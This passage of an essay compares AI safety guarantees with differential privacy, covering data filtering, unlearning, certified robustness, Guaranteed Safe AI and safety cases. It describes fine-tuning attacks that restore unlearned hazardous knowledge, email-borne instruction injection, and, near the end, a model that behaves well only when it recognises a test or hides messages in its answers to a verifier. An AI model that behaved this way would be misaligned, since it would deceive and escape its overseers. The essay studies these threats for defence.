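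The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology, used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The public version of this test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version, in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The filtered models showed no measurable loss of general ability.

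The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards for open models had failed within several hundred steps, often within a few dozen. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could easily train for longer. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, and note that the harmless test material alone cost more than $200,000 to produce, but they did not measure how much text an attacker would need.

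Much of the ability returned when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. O'Brien and colleagues reply that somebody who can find the right document could read it without the model. That is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for an agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds.

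A developer that offers a model only through its own service could even benefit from this. It could use the same filtered model for everyone, but give trusted laboratories access to a database of sensitive research that it withholds from most users.

The experiment partly favoured filtering, because the researchers took their list of filter terms from the same 24,453 documents they later used for fine-tuning. The filter therefore targeted the subject the attack tried to restore. A real developer has to guess which subjects matter, much as a data holder using k-anonymity has to guess which columns an attacker can link. The models were also weaker than others of their size, so the experiments could not test whether a much more capable model could work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

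Filtering training data seems to keep facts, but not tendencies, out of a model. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a willingness to insult people or go along with a harmful request can develop without any particular document. If so, a developer can't use filtering to argue that a model is inclined to behave well. Adding false biology to the training data did not help either, and sometimes improved the filtered models' test scores.

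### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Developers often discover a problem only after training, when retraining could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Machine unlearning instead adjusts the trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. The claim that this removes the knowledge rests on the assumption that a model no longer contains an answer once it stops giving it. Gradient inversion had already shown that failing to extract information doesn't prove it is missing.

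Circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods, works on activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from a prompt. It trains the model to keep these lists unchanged for harmless text and to turn them at right angles to the originals for harmful text. In a list of two numbers, for example, (3, 4) might become (4, −3), which is at right angles to it because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. This should scramble the model's processing of harmful text. But the method changes the model through a small set of added weights, so most of what the model learned can remain in the original ones.

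Re-evaluations in 2024 showed that knowledge often remains in a model after unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes work by Jakub Łucki and colleagues on a model treated with RMU, a well-known unlearning method. Fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. Those examples could not have taught it the missing facts, so RMU must have hidden the knowledge without removing it. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning was about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training.

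Other researchers tried to make the weights themselves resist change. The best-known attempt, TAR, trains a model against simulated tampering. O'Brien and colleagues cite two re-evaluations in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

In their own experiments, the researchers compared circuit breaking with filtering. When they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. A hospital that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident. Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the researchers supplied the dangerous information in the prompt, because it also made the model worse at using that information. Combining the two methods gave the best results overall, but no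 defence they tried withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the answer in the prompt.

Tampering can also help measure how much knowledge a model retains. If many kinds of fine-tuning fail to recover the knowledge, that is evidence that the model lacks it, rather than just not showing it in its outputs. As with a privacy audit, the test gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could recover.

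*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that defences against the fine-tuning of open-weight models still fail easily. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". Researchers had been using different attacks, threat models and measures, so readers could not tell which defence was best.

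Developers have responded with new methods meant to make unlearning last. After some kinds of unlearning, a small change to the model's weights restores the removed knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a remedy that simulates the worst small change during training and trains the model to withstand it. This addresses a known cause of failure, but an attacker may be able to make larger changes than those used in training. *RepSelect* (2026) is another recent attempt. Designers should at least report whether unrelated fine-tuning restores the knowledge, since that test requires few resources and has already exposed weaknesses in earlier methods.

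Unlearning can also remove too much. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that a model may lose safe knowledge close to the forbidden subject while its score on a broad test stays high. For example, a model that has unlearned dangerous virology might give worse answers about vaccines, but its average score across dozens of school and university subjects would hardly change.

Unlearning may still be a useful extra safeguard for a model that users can reach only through the developer's service, because those users can't freely alter the weights. However, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites evidence that examples in a prompt can sometimes restore unlearned knowledge without fine-tuning.

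Information is harder to remove from agents because they also store it outside the model. An agent might lose a fact from its weights and find it again in its saved notes, a search index or a message from another agent. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that tests of the model alone can't establish that information is gone from such a system or will stay gone after later updates.

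## What would a guarantee like differential privacy require in AI safety?

CaMeL's guarantee covers one way in which an agent can go wrong, and data filtering and unlearning come with no guarantee at all. Differential privacy offers more because its definition settles five things before anyone attacks the system:

- Harm means a change in the distribution of outputs that one person's data cause.
- The unit of protection is that person, or one record.
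- The limit holds whatever the attacker knows.
- The losses from several releases add up by a known rule.
- An attack that succeeds too often proves a claimed ε false.

AI developers can get most of these for narrow properties. Nobody has all five for the claim that a general-purpose AI system is safe.

### Harm, units and combination

Harm is the hardest to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper arguing for mathematical guarantees, calls it a vague predicate because people disagree about the borderline cases. Lock-picking instructions, for example, help both burglars and tenants who have lost their keys. A developer can instead measure something simpler, such as how often a chatbot mentions lock picks, but a system trained on that measure may learn to score well and still do harm.

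A precise definition can also miss what people care about. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, and proves that safety, trust and human-level ability are incompatible under its definitions. This definition counts a wrong date as a safety failure but not correct instructions given to a poisoner. The theorem therefore has little bearing on dangers other than false claims.

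Differential privacy got its precise definition by excluding some harms, such as the harm to smokers when a study finds that smoking causes cancer. AI safety can also get precise definitions by limiting them to narrow properties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

One proposed unit for the guarantee is a societal risk curve, which limits how many harmful events of a given size may happen per year. Someone still has to decide whether the limit applies to one model, one company or the whole industry. If a regulator allows each of 20 companies a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster per year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster per year is about 2%.

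Ordinary testing gives no protection against an attacker who knows more than the testers. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

Combining safeguards is difficult for a similar reason. If two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests and their failures are independent, only 0.01% get past both. But an attacker will look for a way to disguise a request so that it gets past both. If every request that gets past one filter also gets past the other, the combined miss rate is still 1%. A developer who can't assume independence can claim only as much protection as the better filter gives, whereas differential privacy's rule for adding up ε doesn't require failures to be independent.

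Tests can refute some safety claims, but showing that failures are rare takes a lot of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. However, a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the distance without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. The result could also become outdated, for example if other drivers learned to cut in front of self-driving cars. Nobody can collect enough trials to measure the risk of a catastrophe that might happen only once.

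### Certified robustness

Randomised smoothing is the AI safety technique most closely related to differential privacy. It protects image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Its inventors called it PixelDP and proved its guarantee using results from differential privacy. Noise that hides a change to one person's record can also hide a small change to a picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter later proved a stronger guarantee by a different method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

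The method makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of that answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer stays the same as long as the attacker's change to the image is smaller than:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each colour value, with the full range of a colour value scaled to 1.

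Suppose σ = 0.5, and the classifier answers "stop sign" for 99% of the noisy copies and "speed limit" for 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. No change smaller than that can alter the answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the network.

In practice, the software has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for a photograph from ImageNet and left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. In their results, certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right and provably still gets right after any change within the radius:

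| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. At a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. A certified radius of 1.16, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, allows a change of less than one level per value. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and shifts every colour value by 100 levels makes a change of about 34, which is 29 times that radius. The sticker might not fool the classifier, but the certificate doesn't cover it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius can't be improved using the two probabilities alone, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

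The guarantee has the same strengths as differential privacy. It is precise, it doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, and a single altered answer inside the radius would be strong evidence of an error. But it ensures only that the answer stays the same, not that the answer is correct.

A guarantee that covers small changes to an input is also hard to extend to language, because the number of characters changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. "Pay Ana" and "pay Ben" differ by three letters, while two requests for the same report may share almost no words. Someone planting instructions in an email can write whole paragraphs, so a limit on the number of changed characters would leave most real attacks outside the guarantee.

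### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what an AI system does in the world. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

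Suppose an AI system plans the flow of electricity through a grid. The world model describes the power lines and the possible range of demand and weather. The specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that any line overheats in the next hour. The verifier checks each plan, and the operator uses only plans that pass. Nobody has to understand how the AI system works, because the proof is about the plan.

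Critics object that this moves the risk into the world model and the specification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that developers would still have to convince people that the model matches reality, and that their time would be better spent studying the threats directly.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes how engineers used formal verification to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dickson expects the same problem with the most serious AI threats, because they involve human bodies and minds that nobody can model precisely.

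*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, argues that a model can be useful without being precise, as long as it errs on the side of caution. For instance, to show that a virus can't infect people, one could check that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a whole body.

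The reply shows how a cautious model can be much simpler than the world, but the example also supports the critics, because a model can be cautious about every danger it includes and still leave one out. Dickson had mentioned that someone could cause harm by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a DNA sequence directly into human cells. A check on how viruses enter cells would not detect this.

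The reply also proposes proofs that cover only a short time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for why this helps. If the world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

(This ε is unrelated to the privacy parameter.) With ε = 0.001, the probability is at least 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup controller if they diverge. The proof then only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety, which is easier than proving that the main controller always behaves well.

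The co-author also argues that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. That is a real advantage, and critics of the US census had it too when the Bureau published its ε. The reply concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. It fits areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

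### What happened to the programme

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple originally led it and hoped to show that AI could run critical systems under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to train specialised models. The programme also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*.

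Nora Ammann, who now leads the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such verifiers had become less likely. Software is a more promising target because its rules are already formal. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood testers' sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter. ARIA's 2026 funding call had separate tracks for teams that build and verify critical components and teams that attack them.

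AI is also making proofs much easier to produce, so people are left to check what has been proved. Ammann expects that people will mostly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, much as the critics had said. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, similarly argues that in mathematics a computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but a human expert often has to check that the theorem means what people think it means.

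World models remain the weaker part. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models of their surroundings in a form that software can analyse formally. However, a model that usually predicts well may still be unsafe to rely on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that mistakes in an agent's observations or memory can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

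### Safety cases

Developers can write a safety case for a system that nobody can specify completely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the usual definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The operator is supposed to keep the document up to date until the system is retired.

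A safety case can combine different kinds of support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists test results, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement and explanations of a model's internal workings, among others. Suppose a hospital wants to show that no incoming email can make its AI assistant send a patient's file to an outsider. It might argue as follows:

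| Claim | Support | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The part that plans actions never reads incoming email | Architectural: a review of the design | A doctor pastes an email into a request |
| Text in an email can't add steps to a plan | Formal: a proof about the planning software | The hospital runs software that differs from the version in the proof |
| The assistant sends files only to approved addresses | Empirical: adaptive attacks by outside testers | An attack that the testers didn't try |

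If each of the three claims has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 3%, whether or not the failures are independent. But the 1% is usually a matter of judgement. The table is useful mainly because it shows defenders which attacks they have to block.

AI companies have begun to write safety cases. In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report arguing that the risk from misaligned behaviour by its current models was very low but not fully negligible. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot, the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophe. The usual plan of showing that a model was incapable of serious harm, had the right goals or was under adequate control proved inadequate for real deployments.

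Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with the conclusion but not the argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) mainly criticized a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which the company had used because most of its tests had become too easy for the model. The survey asked whether the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey couldn't support a claim of very low risk.

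Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR considered the survey inadequate and relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report of such automation during the model's months of public use. Although the claim was probably true, the review was valuable because an outsider checked whether the evidence supported it. But the review's independence was limited because Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

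The next report, in August 2026, showed how a safety case can weaken over time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account, adds that the company revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The earlier argument had therefore depended on a safeguard that didn't work as the company believed.

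Outside scrutiny also varies. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) notes that the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but did not. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, another analysis of the report, separates the eight pathways to harm that the report covers from those it does not, and finds the arguments unsatisfying. Across the industry, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

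### How far the comparison with privacy goes

The strongest parallel with privacy is that attackers can exploit what a designer leaves out, even when the design does limit what it covers. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so attackers sent users different models. k-anonymity protects a list of columns, so attackers used other columns. A list of eight pathways to catastrophe has the same weakness, as does a world model that covers viruses but not gene editing.

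The comparison is weaker when the AI system itself might be the adversary. An auditor can run DP-SGD repeatedly without worrying that it will behave differently during the audit, but a capable model might recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this a major reason why testing alone is insufficient. An AI safety guarantee may therefore have to hold against the system as well as against outsiders.

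One proposal in the reply to critics closely resembles a privacy budget. A dangerous AI system might hide messages in its answers, for example by choosing between several correct solutions to a problem. If the verifier also requires proof that the solution is the only correct one, the system can send at most one bit per question, by answering or declining to answer. Over 1,000 questions that is at most 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text, and an operator could cap the total. But few practical problems have only one correct solution, and limiting hidden messages doesn't protect against a correct answer that is itself dangerous.

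AI safety is easier than privacy in one respect, because some harmful actions can be reversed. A hospital can't take back a patient's diagnosis once it has leaked, but a bank can hold an AI agent's payment for a day and cancel it. A safeguard that sometimes fails can therefore be good enough if someone notices in time to reverse the action. This approach doesn't work for a published open-weight model or a released pathogen, and it works only partly for a self-driving car, which has to keep steering while the backup takes over. Developers should save their strongest guarantees for actions that nobody can undo.

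### Proofs that depend on hard problems

Some proofs depend on an assumption about mathematics. Much of modern cryptography is secure only if certain problems would take any attacker far too long to solve, and nobody has proved that they would. The proof shows that breaking the system is at least as hard as solving one of these problems. If someone finds a fast solution to that problem, the proof remains correct but no longer guarantees that the system is secure.

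On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer and use different mathematics.

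The definition of differential privacy makes no assumption about computing power. It limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of the outputs, so a faster computer or a cleverer algorithm can't extract more from a correct release than the definition allows. Similarly, the certificate for randomised smoothing covers every small change to an image, however hard that change is to find. A system that uses differential privacy may still depend on cryptography, for example to keep people's data secret until it adds the noise.

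A guarantee for an AI system in the world would depend on more ordinary assumptions, such as how people drive or which laboratory equipment is on sale, and these can change without anyone making a discovery. Cryptographers at least know what to replace when an assumption fails. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their move to the post-quantum standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. A safety case needs a similar plan that names who monitors each assumption and what the operator will do if that assumption turns out to be false.
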